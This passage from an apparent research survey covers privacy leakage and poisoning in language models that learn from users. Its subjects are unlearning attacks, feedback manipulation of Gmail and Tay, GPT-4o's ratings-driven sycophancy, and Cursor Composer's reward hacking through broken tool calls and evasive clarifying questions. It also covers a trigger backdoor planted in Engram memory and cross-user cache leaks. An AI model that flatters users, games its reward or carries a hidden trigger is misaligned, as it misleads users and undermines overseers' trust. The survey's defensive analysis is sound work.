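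The search also produced phrases that nobody had written but that would show an attacker what people had been discussing. After an update on messages about ice hockey, for example, the top results named professional teams and described penalty shots.

### Why small, frequent updates reveal more

The approximation that estimates how a write changes a later answer also estimates how one gradient step on n texts changes the loss on a sentence s:

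drop in loss on s ≈ (η / n) × Σᵢ ∇ℓ(s) · ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the texts x₁ to xₙ. If Anna's sentence is the only text, the drop is η times the squared length of its gradient, which is always positive. If her sentence is one of n, its own contribution shrinks to a share of 1/n, and the other texts add contributions that may point either way. Suppose her contribution is 100 times as large as the typical accidental contribution of an unrelated text. The accidental ones partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of n. In a pool of 10,000 texts it is about as large as hers, and the attacker can no longer read her sentence reliably from its drop.

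As with poisoned examples, this protection weakens if the service works through the pool in many steps. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found this when they retrained models from scratch. One phrase scored 3.04 when they added it alone and 3.038 when they also added as much harmless new text as the original training set contained. They conclude that extra data is not a reliable defence.

The result was different when they continued training the old model instead of starting again, and mixing in other text protected rare statements better than repeated ones. Their score was based on relative increases in probability and had no upper limit. One phrase from the political messages scored 215 after an update on those messages alone, and adding Reddit text equal to only 5 per cent of the original training data cut this to 25. The name of a research centre, which appeared 93 times, fell only from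 277 to 199 with the same addition, and still scored 118 when the added text was as large as the original data.

Further training before release had the largest effect. The researchers trained a model on the planted phrase and harmless text. When they then trained it on a second batch of harmless text before giving the attacker access, the phrase's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. A service that releases every small update loses this protection, because the attacker can query the model before further training reduces the leak. Frequent releases also narrow down who wrote a leaked sentence. A change that appears between Monday and Tuesday came from Monday's users, and an attacker who can query the model before and after a single conversation can trace the change to that conversation.

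*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 larger fine-tuned models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and found similar results for subject matter. The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on unrelated web text, subtracts one set of internal signals from the other, and translates the difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful". An AI agent given this information identified specific details of the training subject over 30 times better than agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, but in some cases the model also learned the intended material less well.

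All 33 models were trained on a narrow subject. The study did not test personal adapters, but one trained on a single person's messages about an illness or a divorce might be just as narrow, and its training data would contain no one else's text to dilute the trace.

### What access the attacker needs

The attacks require different levels of access. An attacker with only a chat window can ask for a completion and read the reply. Repeated sampling gives a crude estimate of probabilities, but it is slow. A word with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Membership tests and version comparisons are therefore difficult on a hosted service that returns only text and limits the number of requests, but the model can still recite a sentence it has learned strongly.

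If the service also returns probabilities, the attacker can compute losses directly. The attacks by Salem and colleagues needed only the classifier's output probabilities, not its weights. Adding random noise to those probabilities lowered the accuracy of their single-picture attack on CIFAR-10 by 17 per cent but barely affected the reconstruction of 100 pictures. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found a more promising defence in returning only the few most probable next words, which reduced the leakage without making the visible answers less useful. This defence worked less well for models updated by continued training, which a constantly learning service is more likely to use.

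Hosting also limits access to old versions. Once a provider replaces a model, an attacker can compare it with its successor only if they saved the right outputs before the change. But if a company builds its service on a public base model, anyone can get that earlier version.

Anyone who downloads the weights can run all of these tests at any scale, without the provider noticing, and keep every old version indefinitely. Ran and colleagues assume this access because, they say, commercial interfaces do not return the internal values that their attacks use. The assumption is realistic for published adapters, since people share many of them on sites such as Hugging Face and the base model each one needs is usually public. In *W2T* (2026), simple classifiers predicted attributes of an adapter's training data, such as facial features in photographs or categories of emotion in text, from the adapter's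 weights, without running the model.

### Deleting a person's text from shared weights

If Anna later asks the provider to delete her conversation, erasing the log does not change the model. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues interpret this as requiring the retraining of any model that used the data. Oualha (2025) notes in *SoK*, a survey of privacy techniques, that retraining a large language model may take months. Editing the text out of the weights is difficult because each parameter reflects a mixture of the whole training set.

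To remove Anna's text exactly from a continuously updated model, the service must roll back the model and replay its training, just as it would to remove a poisoned write. If the service trained on her conversation on the third of 300 nights, it must return to the copy from the second night and repeat the remaining 298 nights of training without her text.

Oualha describes two ways to reduce the work of deleting a conversation from a model. SISA divides the training data into shards, trains a sub-model on each, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. With 20 shards, deleting one conversation means retraining only the sub-model that used it, starting from the last copy saved before it was trained on that conversation. Amnesiac unlearning saves the change made by every batch and later subtracts the changes that involved the deleted text. This takes a lot of storage, and the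 subtraction doesn't remove the text's influence on later updates. Approximate methods, which adjust the finished model, need less computation, but *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites several attacks that recovered information such methods were meant to remove.

Wu, Pang and colleagues asked whether even complete retraining is safe when the attacker also has the old model or its saved probabilities. The attack multiplies the difference between the two versions. For each possible next word, it computes

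log q = log p(new) + w × (log p(old) − log p(new))

where q is the attacker's estimate for the deleted text and w is greater than 1. Suppose that after "Anna Reed collects" the old model gives "insulin" a probability of 0.30 and "parcels" 0.35, and that the retrained model gives them 0.10 and 0.35. The old model alone would choose "parcels". With w set to 2, "insulin" scores 0.30² / 0.10 = 0.9 and "parcels" scores 0.35² / 0.35 = 0.35, so the attack chooses "insulin". The deletion itself marked the word. A filter excludes words that the old model considered very improbable, which keeps the output readable.

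The researchers fine-tuned two models on three standard test sets for unlearning, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the texts. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text and tried to reproduce the second half exactly. The table gives the percentage of deleted texts recovered.

| Test set | Model | Retrained model only | Old model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 22.4 |
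| MUSE | Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.3 | 38.4 | 43.8 |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| TOFU | Llama 2, 7 billion | 1.0 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| WMDP | Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.6 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Wu, Pang and colleagues conclude that unlearning can increase leakage, which is true for someone who holds both the old and new models. For everyone else retraining worked, since someone with only the new model could recover at most 1.3 per cent of the deleted texts. On Llama, most of the recovered text could be recovered from the old model alone, and comparing the two models added 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Deletion therefore protects people much better on a hosted service that has withdrawn its old version than in a model that strangers have already downloaded.

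The number of deleted texts made little difference to the attack, so a provider probably cannot hide Anna's request by processing it together with many others. The attack gained less when the old model had trained for longer, because that model already reproduced more of the text on its own. Knowing half of a document is a strong advantage, but an attacker could plausibly have it for records that follow a form. For example, the attacker may know a patient's name and date of birth and want the diagnosis.

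Differential privacy addresses the same leak during training by adding noise that limits how much any one record can change the weights. In *Separable Expert Architecture*, Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026) argue that removing one person's data from shared weights is infeasible without retraining. They propose storing it instead in a small personal component that the provider can delete.

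## What has been observed in deployed products

The attacks described so far took place in controlled experiments. Accounts of deployed products can show whether people try to manipulate a system that learns from them and whether providers pool users' messages and ratings, but they are poor evidence of what caused a behaviour. Feng and colleagues could run the same messages with updates on and off, whereas a company usually changes several things in one release. To confirm that a particular user planted a behaviour, a provider would have to repeat the training without that user's input and find the behaviour gone. None of the companies below describes such a test.

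These accounts also can't show how common attacks are, because companies choose which incidents to publish and can't report attacks they didn't notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list manipulated feedback among 14 kinds of threat to applications built on language models. They argue that researchers have largely neglected the monitoring needed to detect such threats after release.

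| Product | Did user input change the weights? | What the provider pooled | Hostile influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot (2016) | Unconfirmed | Conversations on Twitter | Yes, coordinated |
| Gmail's spam filter (2017–18) | The filter learns from user reports, but Google did not say whether the attacks changed it | Reports of "spam" and "not spam" | Yes, at least four large attempts |
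| BlenderBot 3x, a Meta chatbot (2023) | Yes | Conversations and feedback from a public demo | Some users were hostile, and Meta tried not to learn from them |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT (2025) | Yes | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | None reported |
| Cursor Tab, which suggests code (2025) | Yes | Accepted and rejected suggestions | None reported |
| Cursor Composer, a coding agent (2026) | Yes | Users' responses to the model's work | None reported |

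### Users who set out to manipulate a product

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting racist and other offensive messages. The company apologised two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), reproduced in the AI Incident Database. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Microsoft's Peter Lee, who blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability. According to Tay's website, also quoted in the article, the bot got smarter the more users chatted with it.

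Lee did not explain how the attack worked. According to PCWorld, many people believed that when a user told Tay to "repeat after me", the bot repeated the phrase and also learned it. The Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, classifies Tay as a case of poisoned training data, but it cites only Microsoft's own post and a magazine article. A bot can repeat a sentence on request, or store users' phrases as text and reuse them later, without any change to its weights. Tay therefore shows that a group will organise to corrupt a chatbot, but it is not a confirmed case of poisoned weights.

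Spammers have repeatedly attacked Gmail's spam filter for money. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, describes in *Attacks against machine learning* how some of the most advanced spam groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They were trying to move the boundary the filter learns between good and bad mail, so that later spam would get through. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not say whether any succeeded. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so a successful attack on one component would not necessarily have let the spam through.

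A spam filter is not a language model, but its attackers had the same access as someone who votes on chatbot replies, since they needed only accounts and a button. Bursztein adds that criminals routinely trade accounts and internet addresses on black-market forums because so many services limit what one account can do, which weakens any defence that relies on a cap per account. He also describes people who use reports and ratings against competitors, and advises designers to assume that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized". Such attacks should be expected on chatbot ratings too, once a favourable mention in a chatbot's answers is worth as much to a seller as reaching an inbox is to a spammer.

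Meta's BlenderBot is the clearest case of a company knowingly training a language model on data that included hostile conversations. In *BlenderBot 3*, Meta AI announced a public chatbot that would improve through use, and said it had developed ways to learn from helpful users while ignoring people who tried to trick the model into toxic replies. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues presented BlenderBot 3x, an updated model trained on conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to take part. They acknowledge that these interactions included adversarial and toxic behaviour as well as good conversation.

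Xu, Ju and colleagues also released the conversations, more than six million utterances with identifying details removed, so outsiders can study what hostile users typed. None of the other companies here has released comparable data. However, the presence of hostile text in the pool is not evidence that it changed the finished model. Meta used the conversations to train the next version, so a hostile user had to wait for that version to see any effect and could not adjust an attack from day to day.

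### Honest ratings that changed ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. The next day, OpenAI began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

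OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI updates the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals together score each reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

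An example with invented scores shows how this can happen when every user votes honestly. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

candid: 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid reply scores higher when w, the weight of ratings, is below about 0.29, and the flattering reply scores higher above that. A provider could therefore raise w several times without harm before one more small increase makes the model favor the flattering reply.

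OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. The case is still good evidence that ratings from ordinary users affect the weights of a shared model, so the Dwarkesh Podcast's claim that laboratories throw away the data from deployment is too sweeping. It is also a reason not to rely on the good faith of most voters, since votes can push a model in a harmful direction without any attacker. But votes produce general flattery much more easily than a specific falsehood, because many honest users favour agreeable replies on every subject and hardly any would favour the wrong closing time for a pharmacy. Hillel and colleagues needed deliberate and repeated effort to plant false claims with votes.

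OpenAI's checks before release also failed to catch the problem. The company tried the update on a small number of users and measured their approval, partly through the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This test shared the bias of the training signal, since a model trained to please raters will tend to get good ratings. No automated evaluation before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test results and users' reactions were good. The company later called this the wrong decision.

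### Models that retrain within hours

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's model fairly slowly, making five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, updates its model much faster. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but the accounts of its training use the old name.

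Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jain (2025), writing with two colleagues in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company releases a new version to users, records which suggestions they accept, trains on the results and releases again. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The rule for one suggestion is

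new weights = old weights + step size × reward × gradient of the suggestion's log-probability

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If users accept a kind of suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time. Compared with its predecessor, the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher.

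Here the reward serves as the write gate, and the user sets its value and sign by accepting or rejecting the suggestion. Jain does not discuss hostile users, but the simplified reward allows a rough estimate of their influence. Suppose honest programmers accept a poor suggestion 20 per cent of the time, so the model learns to withhold it. If a share f of the people who see it are attackers who always accept, the acceptance rate becomes 0.2 + 0.8f, which passes the 25 per cent needed for the model to show it once f exceeds about 6 per cent. Suppressing a good suggestion takes more attackers. If honest programmers accept it 30 per cent of the time, attackers who always reject it must make up about 17 per cent of those who see it.

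These are shares of the people who see that kind of suggestion, not of all 400 million requests. Attackers would be unable to reach them for common code, but perhaps not for a software library that few people use. The attackers' code would also have to resemble that of honest programmers, or the model could learn to treat the two groups differently. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion, so the real thresholds are unknown. As with votes on chatbot replies, attackers can only reward a suggestion that the model already makes.

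*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' interactions with it. Each training cycle collects billions of tokens from these interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests before release. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release up to 33 versions a week. In comparisons between groups of users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

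The company reports two cases in which training found a way to raise the reward without doing better work:

- **Broken tool calls.** Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file. The training program discarded every example in which the call was invalid, so a failure after a broken call cost nothing. Training therefore made the model produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures.
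- **Questions instead of edits.** Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and code that it never wrote could not earn a penalty. The model began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor noticed the falling share of edits through its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in a live product than in a simulation, because real users complain, and each complaint helps the company correct the reward. The broken tool calls are a partial counterexample, since the training program discarded exactly the examples in which users had reason to be unhappy. The argument also depends on users wanting the model to do well. A hostile user can deliberately exploit the same gaps in the reward and would not report them.

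The training signal is noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress, which gives some protection against a single hostile user. The five-hour cycle shortens an attacker's wait between attempts. It may also shorten the time that honest users' work takes to erase a planted behaviour, but Cursor has not published measurements of how long a particular influence lasts. The company is exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations. Each would learn from a smaller pool of users, so one hostile or compromised member would have a larger share.

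It is uncertain how many other companies work this way. Jain wrote in 2025 that most providers trained with fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a model every few months. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says developer feedback guided successive versions of its code-completion models, but does not say whether it trains on live use.

### Text memories, and the lack of a confirmed attack on weights

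Attacks on the text memories of assistants are better documented, but they do not change the weights. MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, lists the two kinds of attack separately. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers attacks that get an assistant to save an instruction or preference, and *Poison AI Model* covers attacks that change the weights, including training on poisoned data. Both can change behaviour persistently, so a user who sees only the replies may not be able to tell which has happened. A provider can check by emptying the memory and asking again.

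None of these cases is a confirmed incident in which a hostile user implanted lasting behaviour in the weights of a production language model. Tay comes closest in press accounts, but Microsoft never confirmed the mechanism and withdrew the bot within a day. A memorandum on data poisoning from INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, lists four prominent cases: Tay, attacks on web datasets drawn from Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites, and a research study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None of the last three involves a user who changed a deployed model by talking to it or rating its replies.

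This record is only weakly reassuring. OpenAI noticed its model's sycophancy within two days because it affected conversations on almost any subject. A planted falsehood about a narrow topic could go unnoticed for much longer, since the few people who saw it would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

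## Keeping users' and sessions' weights apart

Changed weights can carry one person's influence, or traces of their text, to another person only if the model uses those weights to answer both. A service can rule this out by isolation. It keeps the base weights fixed and gives each request, session or user a separate writable part, which it loads only for the requests that part belongs to and never merges into the base. For a user u, the model runs on

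weights for u = base weights + changes learned from u

instead of the base weights plus changes learned from everyone.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the service keeps a store of changed weights for Anna Reed's account, and she asks when her pharmacy closes. The server then works through five steps:

1. **Identify the user.** It checks who sent the request and finds the store that belongs to that account.
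2. **Load.** It copies Anna's changes from storage and applies them on top of the base weights.
3. **Run.** The model answers using both.
4. **Write.** If the service learns from the message, it updates only Anna's part.
5. **Save or discard.** It saves the updated part under her account, or deletes it if the change should last only for one request or session. Then it takes her part out of the running model before the next person's request.

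If the server picks the wrong store, or crashes before it removes Anna's part, another customer could get answers from her weights. No learning rule can prevent this, because the fault is in the software around the model. Isolation is also harder because servers normally process many people's requests together in a batch, and each request then needs different weights. Schneider and colleagues point to two existing systems that handle this, one of which serves thousands of adapters from a single base model.

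### Adapters for one session or one user

The simplest approach is to give each conversation its own adapter, which starts at zero and is deleted when the conversation ends, as in the service that Feng and colleagues simulated. At two bytes per entry, a rank-16 correction to one 4,000 by 4,000 matrix takes 256 kilobytes, so correcting a hundred such matrices takes about 26 megabytes of memory while the session is open. Deleting the adapter removes any bad writes, along with everything useful that the model learned in the conversation.

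An assistant that improves over months has to keep the adapter. In the Separable Expert Architecture, Schneider and colleagues give each user a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes that holds a small personal adapter of rank 4, a set of steering vectors and a short list of numbers. The server adds the steering vectors to the model's internal signals at three layers to change the style of its replies. The numbers change how much the model relies on each of four adapters shared by all users, which cover security, programming, data and general subjects. The base model and the shared adapters stay frozen while the personal adapter trains, so nothing learned from the user enters them.

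Schneider and colleagues tested the design with four invented users on models of 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. To look for leaks between users, they measured how much more alike two users' replies were than the shared components would explain. This contamination score was 0.009 on the smaller model and 0.049 on the larger one. The scores are low, but each invented user had a different speciality, which they acknowledge is the easiest case. Similar wording is also only an indirect sign of a leak. Two security specialists with different private facts would make a harder test.

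To remove a user, the provider deletes their folder. Schneider and colleagues checked this by running the model without the folder and comparing the word frequencies in its replies with those in saved replies from the unpersonalised model. Sampled replies vary from run to run, so they allowed a difference of up to twice the normal variation, measured as KL divergence. The difference was within this limit in 82 per cent of cases on the smaller model and 89 per cent on the larger.

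These pass rates depend heavily on the allowance. Only 24 and 17 per cent of cases passed when the allowance equalled the normal variation, but 97 and 99 per cent passed when it was three times as large. Schneider and colleagues attribute the failures to chance, which is plausible because the base weights never changed. They also argue that the passes and failures fall into two separate groups with a sharp boundary at 0.30, but that was simply their threshold, twice the normal variation of about 0.15. They give no scores for replies generated with the folder still loaded, so it is unclear whether the test would detect a failed deletion.

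The assurance therefore comes from the design, and it holds only if the provider finds every copy of the folder. This includes backups and the combined adapter that the server builds from the shared and personal parts to answer a query. Schneider and colleagues warn that a thief who copied the folder could load it into a downloaded copy of the same base model. The provider must also rebuild every personal adapter when it replaces the base model, so it has to keep the user's examples, and a deletion request would have to cover those too. If one of the examples was poisoned, rebuilding the adapter would bring the poison back.

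### Writing to rows that only certain words reach

An adapter affects every answer, while the store proposed in *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) affects answers only when the input contains particular words. The store uses Engram, a DeepSeek design that adds a large table of learned rows to a language model. At each position in the text, a hash function (a fixed calculation that turns tokens into row numbers) determines which rows the model reads.

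In a simplified version, the token "closes" has the number 12 and "at" has the number 30. One hash multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 5, adds them to get 186, and takes the remainder after dividing by 101, which is 85. Another hash divides the same sum by 97, which leaves 89. So when a text ends in "closes at", the model always reads row 85 of one table and row 89 of another. If "opens" has the number 14, the model reads rows 91 and 95 for a text ending in "opens at". Li's models use up to three recent tokens and eight hash functions, so they read about 16 rows for each phrase.

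The model combines those rows into a vector e and adds

α · W e

to its internal signal, where W is a fixed matrix and α is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on both the rows and the current signal. To store the fact that Anna's pharmacy closes at six, the server finds the rows for the end of "My pharmacy closes at" and adjusts them by gradient steps until the model continues with "six". The adjustment also opens the gate. In Li's tests, α at the end of the stored phrase rose from 0.02 to 0.99.

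A text without those tokens reads only unchanged rows, and the rest of the model is also unchanged, so every calculation gives the same result as before. In the influence formula, the gradient of an answer with respect to a row that the input never reads is exactly zero, so the write contributes nothing, whereas an adapter's contribution is at best small. Li checked 16 facts and found no change at any position except the end of the stored phrase. If a longer text contains the phrase partway through, the model's outputs after the phrase can also change, because attention lets later positions use the altered one.

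Li then compared rows with ordinary adapters for 20 invented users on a model with 1.22 billion parameters. The table gives results from the first of three training runs. Loss is in bits per byte, the base-2 loss averaged over the bytes of a text. Indirect questions require the model to reason from a stored fact.

| | Personal adapter | Personal rows | Personal rows and a shared reasoning adapter |
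|---|---|---|---|
| Added loss on unrelated text | 1.784 | 0.00005 | 0.386 |
| Indirect questions answered (per cent) | 6 | 23 | 44 |

An increase of 1.784 bits means the model gave each byte of unrelated text, on average, about 3.4 times less probability than before. These personal adapters had rank 64 and trained for 1,500 steps on a small model that had never learned to follow instructions, so the figure probably overstates the damage from a lighter update. When Li trained personal adapters for four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the average score on indirect questions rose, and at most a fifth of users did worse than with no adapter. When each user's adapter is isolated, any damage affects only that user.

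The stores also differ in size and in how easily a provider can remove a bad write:

| Store | Space per user | For a million users | Removing a bad write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session adapter | About 26 MB while open, in the example above | Nothing after the sessions end | End the session |
| Personal folder (Schneider and colleagues) | 2–5 MB | 2–5 TB | Delete the folder or return to an earlier copy |
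| Personal adapter (Li) | 14.2 MB | 14.2 TB | Delete the adapter or return to an earlier copy |
| Personal rows (Li) | 88 KB for 100 facts | 88 GB | Restore the rows for that phrase |

Restoring a single row to remove one fact could weaken others, because Li adjusts all of a user's rows together when there are many facts.

Swapping rows in and out is fast. In Li's main benchmark, loading a user's rows took 0.03 milliseconds of a 4.4-millisecond request, and the server handled 226 requests a second for 100 users with 100 facts each. These figures imply that the server answered requests one at a time. Li did not test batches, which would need several users' rows available at once. In an earlier benchmark on a smaller model, each request generated a single token, so longer replies would lower the rate considerably.

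The evidence comes from one author, Li of Pine AI, who trained the four models himself because no Engram weights were public. The largest is tiny by current standards. Li stored each fact directly as a phrase and its answer, so no experiment shows how well the method would pick facts out of ordinary chat, where an attacker would intervene. Recall fell as facts accumulated. With 1,000 facts per user, the model's most likely next token was right for 35 per cent of them. When Li stored a fact under one wording, the model answered only half of the rewordings he tried. A planted falsehood would have the same weakness, unless the attacker could get the service to store it under several wordings.

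Users' rows in a shared table interfere when people talk about the same things. Li's paper claims that many users' rows can share one table without interfering because different facts lead to different rows, but "My favourite spice is" leads to the same rows for everyone, so a later write overwrites an earlier one. When Li stacked two sets of personal facts that used the same phrases, recall of the earlier set fell from 64 to 8 per cent. With all 100 users' rows in the table at once, 46 per cent of the probes for leaks between users found one. When the server swapped rows for each request, 7 of 114 probes found a leak, and Li attributes these to users who happened to share an answer. In a shared table, an attacker could overwrite a stranger's fact by storing a different ending to the same phrase.

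Li also tried adding each user's identity to the hash to separate their rows. Leaks fell to between 0 and 0.5 per cent, but the best recall was 46 per cent with 30 facts per user, because the new addresses led to rows that the model had never learned to use. Li therefore recommends swapping rows for each request, so that the table holds only one user's facts at any time.

### What isolation does not stop

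Isolation does nothing against a person who attacks through their own session, as in P-TAP, where the messages poisoned only the attacker's own adapter.

Separating users' weights also leaves a user exposed to text that someone else wrote. If Anna pastes in a letter that gives the wrong closing time, the service may write the error to her own store, where it lasts as long as the store does. Nobody else will see the mistake and report it. The provider can still diagnose the error easily by asking the same question with her store unloaded and comparing the answers. People who share an account or a company store have less protection. Li suggests placing a company's facts beneath each employee's own, which would let one doctored document change the answers that every employee gets.

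Any component that users still share needs separate protection. Li's reasoning adapter learned from the questions and answers of ten other invented users. If a provider trained it on real conversations, it would again be open to the poisoning and leakage that pooled training allows. As a next step, Schneider and colleagues propose updating their shared adapters from users' interactions, using differential privacy.

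A memory component can also arrive already poisoned. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor into Engram-type memory and left the rest of the model unchanged. They first used a model with 14.2 million parameters that chose among five tools. It picked the attacker's tool 96.6 per cent of the time with the trigger present and 0.1 per cent of the time without it. When they changed only the parameters that read and gate the memory's rows, and not the rows themselves, the backdoor still worked 90.3 per cent of the time. Restoring the original row values or closing the gates cut the attack's success rate on the fully poisoned model to at most 0.32 per cent, so the memory carried the backdoor.

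They then attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters and a built-in memory of a related design. After they trained 0.019 per cent of its parameters, it complied with 47.8 per cent of the harmful requests in one test collection and 64.0 per cent in another when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it complied with 0.9 and 0.0 per cent. Each figure comes from a separately trained copy of the model. A person who read the replies to triggered requests disagreed with the automatic judge in 2 of 165 cases.

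The attacker in these experiments had the model's weights, trained the component directly and then distributed the altered model. An ordinary user of a hosted service can do none of this. Their messages change at most their own rows, and they have no access to the shared parameters that read and gate those rows. The result matters to providers that download a base model, because keeping users' rows separate does not protect them if the part they all share is poisoned.

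Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that, before a model loads, compares its files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one, but it would also accept a model poisoned before the publisher signed the list. A service that writes to memory could use the same check for its shared tables and gates, but not for users' own rows, which are supposed to change.

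### When serving software mixes users up

The research on failures in practice concerns cached attention state. As with fast weights, a server has to track which user this state belongs to and which version of the weights produced it.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined systems in which several machines share one cache. Each machine looks up stored state with a key computed from the text and the model's name. In three cache systems for vLLM, a widely used serving program, the key did not identify the adapter, the version of the weights or the customer. Two requests with identical text but different adapters therefore got the same key, and the second received state computed with the first one's adapter.

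To measure the damage, they trained two adapters to label reviews in opposite ways. When the server gave one adapter the other's state, its accuracy on 100 short reviews fell from 94 to 64 per cent. Nobody attacked the system, and it reported no error. In a live test with four servers sharing the load evenly, two of which ran the model at a different numerical precision, 10 per cent of requests received the wrong state. Sending each user's requests to the same machine almost eliminated the problem until the prompts became too varied for one machine's cache.

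The case closest to fast weights involved SGLang, another serving program. Its cache keys did identify each adapter, but only by name and file path. After the researchers replaced an adapter's weights without changing its name or path, the new adapter received the old one's cached state for the entire 5,376-token prompt. An adapter that learns from its user also keeps its name and path while its weights change with every write.

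A provider that deletes a poisoned adapter must also delete the cached state computed with it. Song and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 92 to 76 per cent when only the first quarter of a prompt's state came from the wrong version. A poisoned adapter could similarly keep influencing the model through cached state after the adapter is deleted. Feng and colleagues found a related effect when they removed an adapter but kept the conversation it had helped to write.

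Song and colleagues propose including in the cache key a fingerprint of the adapter's contents, the version of the weights and a private value for each customer. This stopped the mix-ups and changed the latency of requests that used the cache by at most 0.34 milliseconds. For weights that change constantly, the larger drawback would be lost reuse, since each write changes the fingerprint. Suppose a conversation has 12 turns of 500 tokens, and the service updates the adapter after each one. The server processes 6,000 tokens in all if it can reuse the cache, but 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 39,000 if it recomputes the whole conversation after every write. A provider might accept slightly outdated state within one person's session, where it can't expose anyone else's data, and require exact matches everywhere else.

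The private value also protects against a timing leak. A server answers faster when it already has the state for a prompt, so an attacker can time candidate prompts to find out which one someone else sent. Some servers let customers add a secret value to their requests to prevent this, but the shared caches did not use it, and the attacker picked the right prompt out of 100 candidates 93 per cent of the time.

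A server that restores saved sessions can give one user access to another's. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, studied llama.cpp, a program for running models locally that can save and reload a conversation's state. They gave two clients separate, valid passwords and had one request the other's saved conversation. The server loaded it in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model repeated a secret from the victim's conversation when the intruder asked it to continue. The server checked that the client had a valid password but not that the client owned the state. A saved adapter behind the same check would be just as exposed, and it would give the intruder everything the model had learned from the victim, not just one conversation.

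Discarded data can also remain in memory. After 12 people had used the same server in turn, Ibrahim and colleagues found text from 11 of them still in its memory, in 110 copies. Erasing some of the places where the program kept prompts cut this to 78 copies, but text from 11 people remained. Only a program running on the same machine under the same user account could read it, so an ordinary remote customer could not. But a service that promises to discard a session's weights has to overwrite the memory that held them, because releasing the memory leaves the numbers there until something else replaces them.

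In 2023, a bug in ChatGPT's caching system let some users see the titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the incident in *Here is a GIFT*. They also exploited a known flaw in an older version of vLLM to make the server use the first user's cached state for everyone. When two test users, Alice and Bob, each introduced themselves, the model greeted both as Alice.

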